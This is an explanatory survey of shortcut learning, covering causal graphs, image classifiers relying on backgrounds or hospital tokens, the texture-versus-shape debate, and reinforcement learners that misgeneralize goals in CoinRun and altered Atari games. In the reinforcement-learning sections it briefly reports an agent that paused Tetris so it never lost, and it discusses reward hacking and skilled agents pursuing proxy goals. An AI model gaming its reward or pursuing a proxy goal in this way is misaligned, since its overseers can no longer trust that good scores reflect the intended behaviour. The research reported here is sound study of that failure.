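# Shortcut learning and causal structure in neural networks, reinforcement learners and language models

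## What is a shortcut, and what is causal structure?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a trained system to rely on a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but has no stable connection to that answer. In the usual example, a classifier (a program that assigns each image to a category) learns to recognize cows by the grass under them, because most photographs of cows show pasture. It can label nearly all cow photographs correctly this way, but it fails on a cow on a beach.

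The example comes from Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), who gave three photographs of cows to a commercial recognition service in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. The service labeled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For two pictures of cows by the sea, its five most confident labels included "beach" but not "cow". To measure the problem, the researchers trained a network on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras at ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it on new pictures from those sites and from nine others. It misclassified 19% of the pictures from familiar sites and 41% of those from new ones, although the mix of species was similar. When they cropped each picture to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%. Background therefore explains part of the problem but probably not all of it, since lighting and camera type also vary from site to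 site.

Models newer than the classifiers of 2018 also make errors of this kind. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looked for them in models that answer questions about images and were trained on large, varied collections of pictures and text. The study began with 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. It kept 124 for which human annotators blamed a misleading cue, such as an umbrella in a sunny scene, and for which at least one of three models scored at least 30 points higher on synthetic versions of the scene without that cue. All 15 models tested scored below the guessing rate of 40.7% on these questions, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Because the selection favored failures, the result shows that such errors persisted in the models of 2025, but not how common they were.

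Animals learn shortcuts too. Clever Hans was a horse in Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans* (1907), found that Hans answered 90 to 100% of questions correctly when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10% when the questioner did not. With large blinders on, Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he could not. His cue to stop was a tiny, involuntary upward jerk of the questioner's head at the last correct tap. When Pfungst asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but delayed the cue by staying bent forward until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14.

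### Rules that pass one test and fail another

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of shortcut learning. To define it, they sort decision rules by the tests they pass, and later work has built on this definition. A decision rule is any way of getting from an input to an answer, such as "grass, therefore cow".

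Many rules fit the training data, and together they form a set T. Some of them amount to memorizing the data, and those fail on any new picture. A smaller set, H, also passes a test drawn from the same source as the training data. Engineers ordinarily run this test: they shuffle a dataset, hold part of it back and measure accuracy on that part, which contains the same sort of cow on the same sort of pasture. A still smaller set, S, also keeps working under distribution shift, when the data differ from the training data in some systematic way. So S ⊆ H ⊆ T, and a shortcut is a rule in H but outside S. Since every shortcut passes the held-out test by definition, no score on that test, however high, can rule a shortcut out.

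To show this in a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and moons, which were also smaller, appeared in the other two corners. Shape, size and position each gave a perfect rule, and nothing in the data favored one over another (researchers call this underspecification). The network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. A convolutional network could not have taken that shortcut because it applies the same filters across the whole image, so the shortcuts a system can learn depend on its design as well as its data.

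### Core and spurious features

A core feature is one whose relation to the correct answer stays the same across the conditions of interest. A spurious feature predicts the correct answer in training, but only through a correlation that may not hold elsewhere. Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the task. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) give the example of a program that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The water behind a bird is spurious if the program is meant to classify birds by their own characteristics, but it would be the relevant feature, and the bird's body the spurious one, if the program were meant to classify by habitat. Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds do live near water) from those that data collection creates, as when only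 the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

Statisticians use "spurious" differently, for any correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. Both the tidal range and the brightness of the night depend on the phase of the moon, and changing the tide would not brighten the sky, so to a statistician the correlation between them is spurious. But it is also dependable, so a program that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well. Very few of the 65 machine-learning papers that Bell and Wang first examined relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead asked whether a correlation was relevant to the task, whether it generalized to new data, whether a human would use it, or whether using it did harm. These standards can conflict. For example, the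 correlation between moonlight and tides generalizes, but few people would use it to predict the tide.

### A small causal graph

Why do some correlations last while others break? The standard tool for answering is the causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. A pneumonia detector that Geirhos and colleagues describe makes a convenient case. It did well on chest X-rays from a number of hospitals and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had picked up signs of which hospital a scan came from, among them a metal token that technicians place on the patient, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. In simplified form:

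token position ← hospital → pneumonia → shadow on the lung

"Hospital" here covers everything local, including which patients come in. The hospital influences both the token and the disease, so the two are correlated even though no arrow joins them. This is called confounding, where a common cause produces a correlation between two things that do not affect each other.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, which cuts its link to its usual causes. If a researcher orders every technician to put the token on the left, its position no longer depends on local habit, so the arrow from hospital to token disappears. The rest of the graph stays the same. The notation for this intervention is do(token = left). Pfungst's delayed head movement was an intervention too, because it cut the link between the cue and the right answer.

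Some invented numbers show how far seeing and doing can differ. Suppose that two hospitals supply equal numbers of scans, that 40% of patients at hospital A and 10% at hospital B have pneumonia, and that the token is on the left in 90% of scans at A and 10% at B. Among scans with a left-hand token, 37% show pneumonia. Putting every token on the left would change nobody's lungs, and the rate would be the overall 25%. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the general formula for a graph in which one measured variable Z affects both X and Y:

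P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z)

With the hospital as Z, this is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.25. Using the token makes a classifier more accurate at the two hospitals it was trained on, but at a third hospital with different practices, it doesn't improve accuracy and may reduce it.

Fragile correlations can also arise without a common cause. Steinmann and colleagues point to the chain A → B → C, in which A predicts C well until somebody sets B from outside.

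### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this notation, sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels.

| Level | Notation | An everyday question | The X-ray case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y \| x) | What does a symptom reveal about a disease? | How likely is pneumonia when the token is on the left? |
| Intervention | P(y \| do(x)) | If I take aspirin, will my headache go? | How likely would pneumonia be if every token were on the left? |
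| Counterfactual | P(y_x \| x′, y′) | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | The detector flagged this scan, with its token on the left. Would it have done so with the token on the right? |

The counterfactual expression stands for the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

The levels form a ladder because information from a lower level alone does not settle questions at a higher one. A shop owner can't tell from sales records alone what would happen if she doubled the price, because customers would react to the change. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of storks, whose numbers can help predict a region's birth rate even though importing more storks would not raise it. Experiments have limits too, because nobody can treat a patient and then go back and leave the same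 patient untreated. Pearl's rule allows lower-level information to answer a higher-level question when it is combined with assumptions. The formula above, for example, calculates the effect of an intervention from observed frequencies by assuming that the graph is correct.

Neural networks are easier to experiment on than patients because a researcher can run the same network on the same scan twice, moving the token between runs, and compare the outputs. It is difficult to change the token without changing anything else in the scan.

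### Effects of the label can be core features

A core feature can be an effect of the label rather than a cause. In the X-ray graph, the arrow runs from pneumonia to the shadow on the lung, and the shadow is the feature a doctor would want the classifier to use. Schölkopf and colleagues use the term "anticausal prediction" for predicting a cause from its effect. Their example is recognizing a handwritten digit, where the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the marks on the page. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) say in *Generalization in anti-causal learning* that most machine-learning tasks are anticausal.

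Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, determine whether an image causes its label or the reverse by asking whether somebody could have changed the label by editing the image beforehand. Editing an image of a skin lesion would not have changed a biopsy result, because the laboratory examined tissue, and the disease caused the lesion's appearance. It could have changed a dermatologist's label of "benign" or "suspicious" if the dermatologist chose it after looking at the lesion in the image, so in that case the image is a cause of the label. Labels taken from radiologists' reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may also have read the blood tests.

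The direction of causation affects what "stays the same" means. Suppose the shadow appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. By Bayes' rule, a patient with a shadow has an 84% chance of pneumonia at hospital A, where the disease is common, and a 47% chance at hospital B. The disease marks the lung in the same way at both hospitals, so a classifier that relies on the shadow needs only an adjustment for the local rate of disease. That adjustment would not fix a classifier that relies on the token if it were used at a hospital where technicians place the token by a different custom.

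### What plays the part of the label

An image classifier learns from pairs of an image x and a label y, which is usually supplied by people. For each image, the network outputs a probability for every category, and a loss function scores the output, most often as minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Training adjusts the network's parameters in many small steps to reduce the average loss over the n examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) points out that this objective does not account for the spurious attribute. If grass in the image lowers the average loss as much as a cow's outline does, the objective does not favor the outline.

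At each step, a reinforcement learner receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward, which is a number from a function that its designers wrote. Training adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to raise the expected total E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward takes the place of a label, since nobody marks the correct action. Because the agent's actions set variables in its surroundings, its data go beyond passive observation. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) accordingly matches bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, to Pearl's level of intervention, and the training of classifiers to association. An agent that acts can still learn something other than what its designers intended. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed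 to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game so that it never lost.

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text. The next token is the label, so the text supplies its own labels, and the loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. Developers then train the model further on example answers, on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, or on tasks where a program can check the result. In the last two cases, a reward replaces the next token as the training signal. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) studies the simplest such reward, 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and applies the distinction between core and spurious features to reasoning. In a mathematics problem, the core feature is the logical structure that leads to the answer, while variable names, sentence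 length or trigger words may be spurious. The paper assumes that in training the spurious pattern predicts the reward so well that the logical structure adds almost nothing to the prediction. This is a strong assumption, and real training data may meet it only in part. Whether or not it holds, a correct final answer earns 1 whichever feature produced it.

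## How are shortcuts found in image classifiers?

A classifier that relies on a shortcut passes the ordinary held-out test, so researchers need other tests to detect it. They break accuracy down by group, map the pixels that influence the answer, edit the image, or build images in which two cues indicate different classes. A long dispute over whether classifiers rely on texture or shape is partly about what these tests measure.

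### Accuracy by group

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset for studying reliance on backgrounds. Each picture combines a photographed landbird or waterbird with a new background of land or water, which makes four groups. In the training set, about 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background.

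| Group | Training images | Share | Would a rule based only on background be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | Yes |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | Yes |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | No |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | No |

A rule that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95%, and wrong on every image in the two mismatched groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, in the standard way, by minimizing the average loss. It scored 97.3% on test images overall but 60.0% on the group where it did worst, a figure known as worst-group accuracy. Errors in the mismatched groups barely affect the average because those groups are so small. If a classifier got 40% of the waterbirds on land wrong, its average accuracy would fall by only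 about half a percentage point.

The training results didn't reveal the problem either. The network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but hadn't learned to handle new exceptions like these. Changing the training settings greatly lowered worst-group accuracy but barely changed the average. With a strong penalty on large parameters, average accuracy was 95.7% and worst-group accuracy was 21.3%. When the researchers stopped training early, the figures were 93.8% and 6.7%, close to what the background rule alone would score.

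The same pattern appeared in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. The network's accuracy was 94.8% on average but 41.1% on the worst group.

Average accuracy also depends on how much each group counts. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) points out that the Waterbirds test set has a different balance of groups from the training set, so a plain average over test images measures something different from an average weighted to match training. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that standard training averages 98.1% with the groups weighted as in training and 88.1% with the four groups weighted equally. Worst-group accuracy was 70.7%, more than ten points above Sagawa and colleagues' figure, so this number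 evidently varies a good deal with how the network is trained.

The main weakness of the method is that somebody has to suspect the background and label it in every test image before computing the score, so the method would not reveal a shortcut that nobody had thought of. A low score also has more than one possible explanation. The network may be following the background, it may have seen too few waterbirds on land, or the species in that group may be hard to recognize.

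High worst-group accuracy can also be misleading, because a group can contain a mixture of species. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species made up the smaller Waterbirds groups and tested several training methods designed to maintain accuracy on such groups. One method, PDE, had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method on the original data, but its accuracy dropped by about 34.7% after the change.

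### Attribution maps

An attribution map marks the pixels that most influence a classifier's output. One common method is to calculate the gradient ∂f_c/∂x_i, which measures how fast the score f_c for category c changes as the value of pixel x_i changes. Another is to cover one patch of the image at a time and record how far the score falls. If the map for a photograph of a cow is bright over the grass and dark over the animal, grass is a likely shortcut. A researcher can find it this way without suspecting grass beforehand, which isn't possible with group accuracy.

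*Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* (2025) uses a variation on the second approach, adjusting a closed outline until it encloses the region that a classifier depends on most. These regions were small, and removing a few local features could overturn the decision. More complex outlines located the regions more precisely, but the classifier can respond to an outline as if it were an object, which affects the result. The paper therefore recommends outlines of moderate complexity.

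An importance map shows which parts of an image influence the classifier, but it is often unclear which properties of those parts matter. If the map highlights a bird's wing, the classifier could be using the wing's color, feather pattern or outline. Importance maps also failed to reveal a shortcut in agents that play the video game Pong.

Some cues have no specific location in an image. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration developed a tool called G-AUDIT that looks for possible shortcuts in medical datasets before anyone trains a model on them. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026), the attributes most likely to cause bias in one image dataset were image height, image width and year of collection. A classifier might pick up on any of these through sharpness or proportions,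 which affect every pixel, so no bright spot on a map would reveal the shortcut. An audit like this finds cues that a model could exploit but, unlike a map, doesn't show whether a particular model uses them.

### From chest X-rays to edited images

One of the best-known medical cases is a pneumonia detector that picked up on metal tokens, described in a 2018 study by John Zech and colleagues, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They also trained another network to identify the hospital a scan came from, and it was almost perfectly accurate. Heatmaps of the image regions that influenced its predictions were bright at the corners where technicians place the tokens. This showed that a scan contains enough information to identify the hospital, which the shortcut requires.

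In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), Alex DeGrave and colleagues examined COVID-19 detectors. Developers had typically taken scans of infected patients from one source and scans of uninfected patients from another, so anything that differed between the sources predicted the disease. The detectors did well on scans from familiar sources and much worse on scans from new hospitals. Attribution maps highlighted text markers and the edges of the image as well as the lungs.

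Testing a classifier at a new hospital reveals that there is a problem, and a saliency map suggests where to look for it. To find out whether a given feature changes the classifier's answer, researchers need a counterfactual test, in which they edit that feature and leave the rest of the scan unchanged. A diseased lung is much harder to edit than a metal token, so researchers have used image generators to do it.

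*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses a text prompt to add signs of a disease to a real chest X-ray while trying to leave the rest of the patient's anatomy unchanged. The researchers wanted to test for a shortcut that earlier work had largely overlooked. Developers usually train one model to detect many diseases, and sick patients often have several, so a model may learn to treat any sign of illness as evidence for every disease it was trained to detect.

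A radiologist and a radiology resident first checked 800 edited scans and judged 93% of them realistic. For six of the eight conditions, the requested finding appeared in 89 to 99% of cases. Emphysema (76%) and lung nodules (70%) appeared less reliably, so Cooke and colleagues dropped both. They then took scans in which radiologists had reported nothing abnormal and made six edited versions of each, adding one condition per version. They ran the original and edited scans through four existing models and recorded how the predictions changed for the conditions they had not added.

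In all four models, adding one condition changed the predictions for all the others. Adding edema (fluid in the lungs), for example, changed the predicted probability of a hernia. The effect was smallest overall in a model called Ark+, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for every other condition. The paper reports percentile increases of 20 to 58%.

Some of this probably isn't a shortcut. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the scans to which the program was supposed to add only edema, and in 35 to 50% of those edited for other conditions. A model that predicted an enlarged heart on these scans may have been right. Pneumonia is also common in patients with lung cancer, so a doctor who saw a mass might reasonably think pneumonia more likely. The hernia result is harder to explain this way, because the two readers found that the program mostly did not add medically unrelated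 conditions.

Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that a generator may also leave traces that no human reader can see. A model could then be responding to the editing itself. One way to check would be to pass a scan through the generator without adding disease and see whether the model's predictions still change. The 93% figure for realism warrants some caution, because the readers saw no real scans for comparison.

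Cooke and colleagues note that existing interpretability tools help to identify shortcuts but do not measure how much the shortcuts affect a model's performance. Unlike maps, edited scans let researchers measure how much a prediction changes when one finding is changed. Whether that measures the effect of the finding alone depends on whether the edit changed anything else in the scan.

### Texture or shape?

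Researchers have also edited images to find out what sort of feature an image classifier uses to recognize ordinary objects. Much of this work uses networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed the "texture hypothesis" that convolutional networks (CNNs) rely more on object textures than on global object shapes to recognize objects. To test it, they used an algorithm to make cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the shape of an airplane with the texture of a clock. A network that labels this image "clock" is relying more on texture than on shape. The networks classified the images by texture more often than by shape, while people mostly classified them by shape.

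The usual way to summarize such a test is to count only the answers that match one of the two cues and calculate

texture bias = texture answers / (texture answers + shape answers)

This ratio leaves out how often the network recognized neither shape nor texture. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reports results for five leading networks on images that conveyed shape only through an outer contour. On average, the networks gave the shape answer in 35% of trials and the texture answer in 27%, for a texture bias of 44%, which indicates a slight preference for shape. But in almost 40% of trials they gave neither answer. People asked to name the shape were right 87% of the time, and people asked to name the texture were right 56% of the time. The human and network tasks differed, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but the networks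 were clearly much worse at recognizing shape than their texture bias alone would suggest.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised several objections to the 2018 experiment. The algorithm that transfers texture also carries over color and pieces of outline, so a "texture' answer may be based on those instead. It also spreads the texture over the background, which gives the texture category more of the image. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them toward shape.

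Their more basic objection was that when cues conflict, a network may classify by one because it is conspicuous, even if the network doesn't depend on that cue in ordinary photographs. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. Their 800 photographs came from 16 everyday categories. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths out fine detail but keeps edges fairly sharp, and color by turning the photographs gray. They disrupted global shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. Twenty people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose its category from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons.

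A ResNet50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy when texture was weakened and 83% when global shape was disrupted. It kept 28% when local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, was disrupted, while people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased toward texture.

The paper's own measurements make this conclusion less certain. The filter left about half of the texture (0.52 on a scale where the untouched image scores 1), while shuffling the 6 × 6 grid left only 0.18 of the shape. The network therefore lost far more shape than texture, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between 80% and 28% reflects which cue it relies on. The gap between the network's 28% and the human 76% is better evidence because both scores come from the same condition.

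Weakening one cue can also understate its importance when cues are redundant. If a network can recognize a cat from either its fur or its ears, it would keep working after removing either one alone, so both cues would look unimportant in the test. Burgert and colleagues may have made this more likely by mostly picking photographs that a ResNet50 had classified with the most confidence, since such photographs may well contain several good cues.

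In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a larger comparison in the journal *iScience*. They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories and compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs, as Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports. Some images were plain black silhouettes. Others showed a texture, such as fur, with no outline. In a third kind, many small copies of an object filled the frame, which kept the object's internal details but destroyed its usual outline. No network fully reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when recognition depended on the silhouette alone.

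The three designs measure different things:

| Study | Change to the image | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues, 2018 | The shape of one object with the texture of another | Which cue wins when the two disagree |
| Burgert and colleagues, 2025 | One cue weakened, the others mostly kept | How much accuracy depends on having that cue |
| Kato, He and colleagues, 2026 | Some cues removed, such as everything but the silhouette | How well a network manages with what is left |

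These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A network that makes little use of overall shape would be expected to do badly on silhouettes and also to keep 83% of its accuracy when someone scrambles an object's overall shape. The 2018 hypothesis compared texture with *global* shape, and the figures from Burgert and colleagues for that comparison (80% and 83%) are nearly equal. Their large effect was for local shape, which the cue-conflict images had mixed with texture. So part of the disagreement is about whether a short piece of outline counts as shape or as texture.

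An older experiment supports this reading. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) disrupted the overall shape of objects while keeping their local edges. Human accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the same labels as before. Altering the local contours instead made the networks fail but gave people no difficulty. Surface texture also appeared to be as strong a cue as shape for the networks, which fits less well with the claim that they rely mostly on local shape.

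Researchers still disagree about that claim. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) accepts that cue-conflict images measure which cue dominates when shape and texture conflict, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. It adds that a network that gives the texture answer may still encode shape in its intermediate layers. Neither point establishes how much a network's performance would drop if texture and local shape were weakened equally.

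In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) test how models process shape without making them choose between shape and texture. Each pair of images in the test uses the same pieces, arranged to depict two different objects. A model can tell the objects apart only by how the pieces are arranged, so a control network limited to small patches scores at chance. Other models' scores varied widely.

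Researchers also disagree about what causes the weakness. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper from the chip company BrainChip, argues that texture bias comes from the architecture of convolutional networks and that more data or better training will not remove it. The results from Burgert and colleagues count against a strong version of this view. A ResNet50 with a modern training recipe kept 62% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted, compared with 28% for the same architecture with basic training. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65%. But some other convolutional networks, including versions of EfficientNet and MobileNet, remained heavily dependent on local shape. Reduced dependence on local shape also doesn't show that a network has learned to recognize an object from its silhouette, so the architecture could still limit that ability.

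Using texture is not always a shortcut. Burgert and colleagues found that models trained on satellite and aerial images rely more on texture than models trained on everyday photographs, while medical models rely more on color. The texture of a forest seen from above may be a core feature. Fur is a dependable sign of a cat in photographs, and it becomes a shortcut only if the classifier must also recognize cats in drawings or silhouettes.

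## How do reinforcement learners come to follow the wrong cue?

A reinforcement learner can take a shortcut even when its reward is correct. This can happen when another goal, known as a proxy goal, requires nearly the same behavior in training as the intended goal, so pursuing either one earns about the same reward. If the agent later acts competently in unfamiliar situations but appears to pursue the proxy, researchers call the failure goal misgeneralization.

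### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right while avoiding obstacles that kill it on contact. Only the coin gives a reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on a huge number of them and cannot succeed by memorizing a few.

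Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then placed the coin at a random reachable spot in each test level. The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally went past the coin to the end of the level.

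The share of coins collected is a poor measure of this failure, because a character running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment (*CoinRun*, 2023), their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. They think the trained agent's small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it. Even an agent they retrained to seek the coin, using their company's own method, collected it in only 71.70% of levels.

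Langosco and colleagues also varied the training levels. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of them made the failure much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah, Varma and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that an agent trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of the level still learned to collect them anywhere. A maze game required more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner, then enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. The mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

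"Go right" and "go to the wall" are both proxies that fit the CoinRun training levels. To tell them apart, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, which supports "go right". One output of the agent's network, the actor, chose the actions. The other, the critic, estimated how much reward would follow and guided the actor's training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The actor and critic had therefore learned different proxies from the same rewards.

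### Losing a skill or pursuing another goal

An agent that does badly in a new situation may have lost its skill. It may get stuck, for example, or run into lava. The CoinRun agent kept its skill and used it to reach the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues define this difference by comparing two explanations of the agent's path τ. On one explanation, the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward function R. On the other, it comes from a "device" d, a mechanical rule with no goal. The probability of the path under each is

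p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

where η is the weight given to each reward function or rule in advance. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward at test is low but the agent explanation is, on average, the more probable one.

The researchers checked this definition on artificial paths through a small grid. The agent explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. Nobody can compute these sums for a large environment, so researchers usually judge by watching what the agent does. "Goal" here describes behavior, and using the term does not require showing that the network represents a goal internally.

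The distinction matters for safety because, as Langosco and colleagues argue, an agent that has lost its skill can cause only accidents, while a skilled agent with the wrong goal can cause much worse outcomes. The wrong goal can also be a means to the right one. In another of their games, an agent earned reward only by opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When it was then placed in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. The reward function was correct in all these games, unlike in reward hacking, where an agent exploits a flaw in the reward.

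### Following the opponent's paddle

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The game moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent can therefore position its own paddle by following the opponent's. In causal terms, the ball's position determines both where the opponent's paddle is and where the agent's paddle should be.

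In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) broke the link between the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong. They edited the game's memory so that the opponent stood still after returning the ball and moved again only once the agent had hit it back. The ball was still visible. Agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, had averaged 16.0 points in the ordinary game, where scores run from −21 to 21. Against the "lazy" opponent, they averaged −12.6. Importance maps highlight the ball as well as both paddles, so they don't reveal the agents' reliance on the opponent's paddle.

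### What failing an easier game shows

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) expanded HackAtari to more than 224 variations of 33 games. Most of the changes were meant to make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same. The researchers took agents trained with six algorithms on only the original games and tested them on about 30 variations of 17 games. Average performance dropped for every algorithm.

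An online study tested whether the changes made the games easier for people. Its analysis covered 128 of the participants, each of whom practiced one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation for 15. Human scores rose in the variations of 13 games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had a new layout. IMPALA, the most robust of the six algorithms, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

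| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway | Cars stop, so crossing the road is safe | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing | Player's boxer is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

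Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. They reason that a simpler game requires no extra skill, so an agent that fails it must have been choosing correct actions for the wrong reasons.

The earlier study can help test that inference, because Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO agents directly on the variations. In Pong, those agents averaged 18.1 points against the lazy opponent. The algorithm could therefore master the game without the misleading cue, and the other agents failed because of what they had learned in the ordinary version, which is good evidence of a shortcut.

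Agents trained directly on a version of Kangaroo without enemies still scored 0, as did agents trained on a version of Donkey Kong without barrels. In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching monkeys and by reaching a joey at the top of the screen. Without the monkeys, an agent that never learned to reach the joey may have no way to score, which could explain the 0. Delfosse and colleagues trained for only 10 million frames, compared with 200 million in the later study, so agents might have learned to reach the joey with longer training.

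The Boxing result is ambiguous for another reason. A network that has never seen a red boxer may fail to locate its own player, which would be a loss of skill. Recognizing the player by color could also be called a shortcut, and the drop in score doesn't distinguish between the two descriptions.

The comparison also favors people in several ways. They always played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice. The sample instructions for Freeway included a notice that all the cars were stopped, which the agents did not get. People also had more room to improve. They averaged −15 in Pong before the change, so PPO ended only about 3 points below the human average even after its score fell by 33 points. The human results are good evidence that most of the variations are not harder for people, but they do not show why an agent fails.

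Blüml and colleagues also tested object-centric agents, which receive information about the objects on the screen instead of the raw picture. Color changes barely affected them. Agents called SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees, lost less than 30% of their performance on 9 of the 15 games, and their overall drop was the smallest of any agent tested. In Pong, two PPO agents that saw only masked images of the objects scored 18 and 19 points in the ordinary game and still scored 12 against the lazy opponent. The form of the input can therefore make a large difference even with the same learning algorithm. But most changes to gameplay still caused large drops in all the object-centric agents, and those tested on Kangaroo without enemies scored 0, like the other agents.

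### Copying an expert

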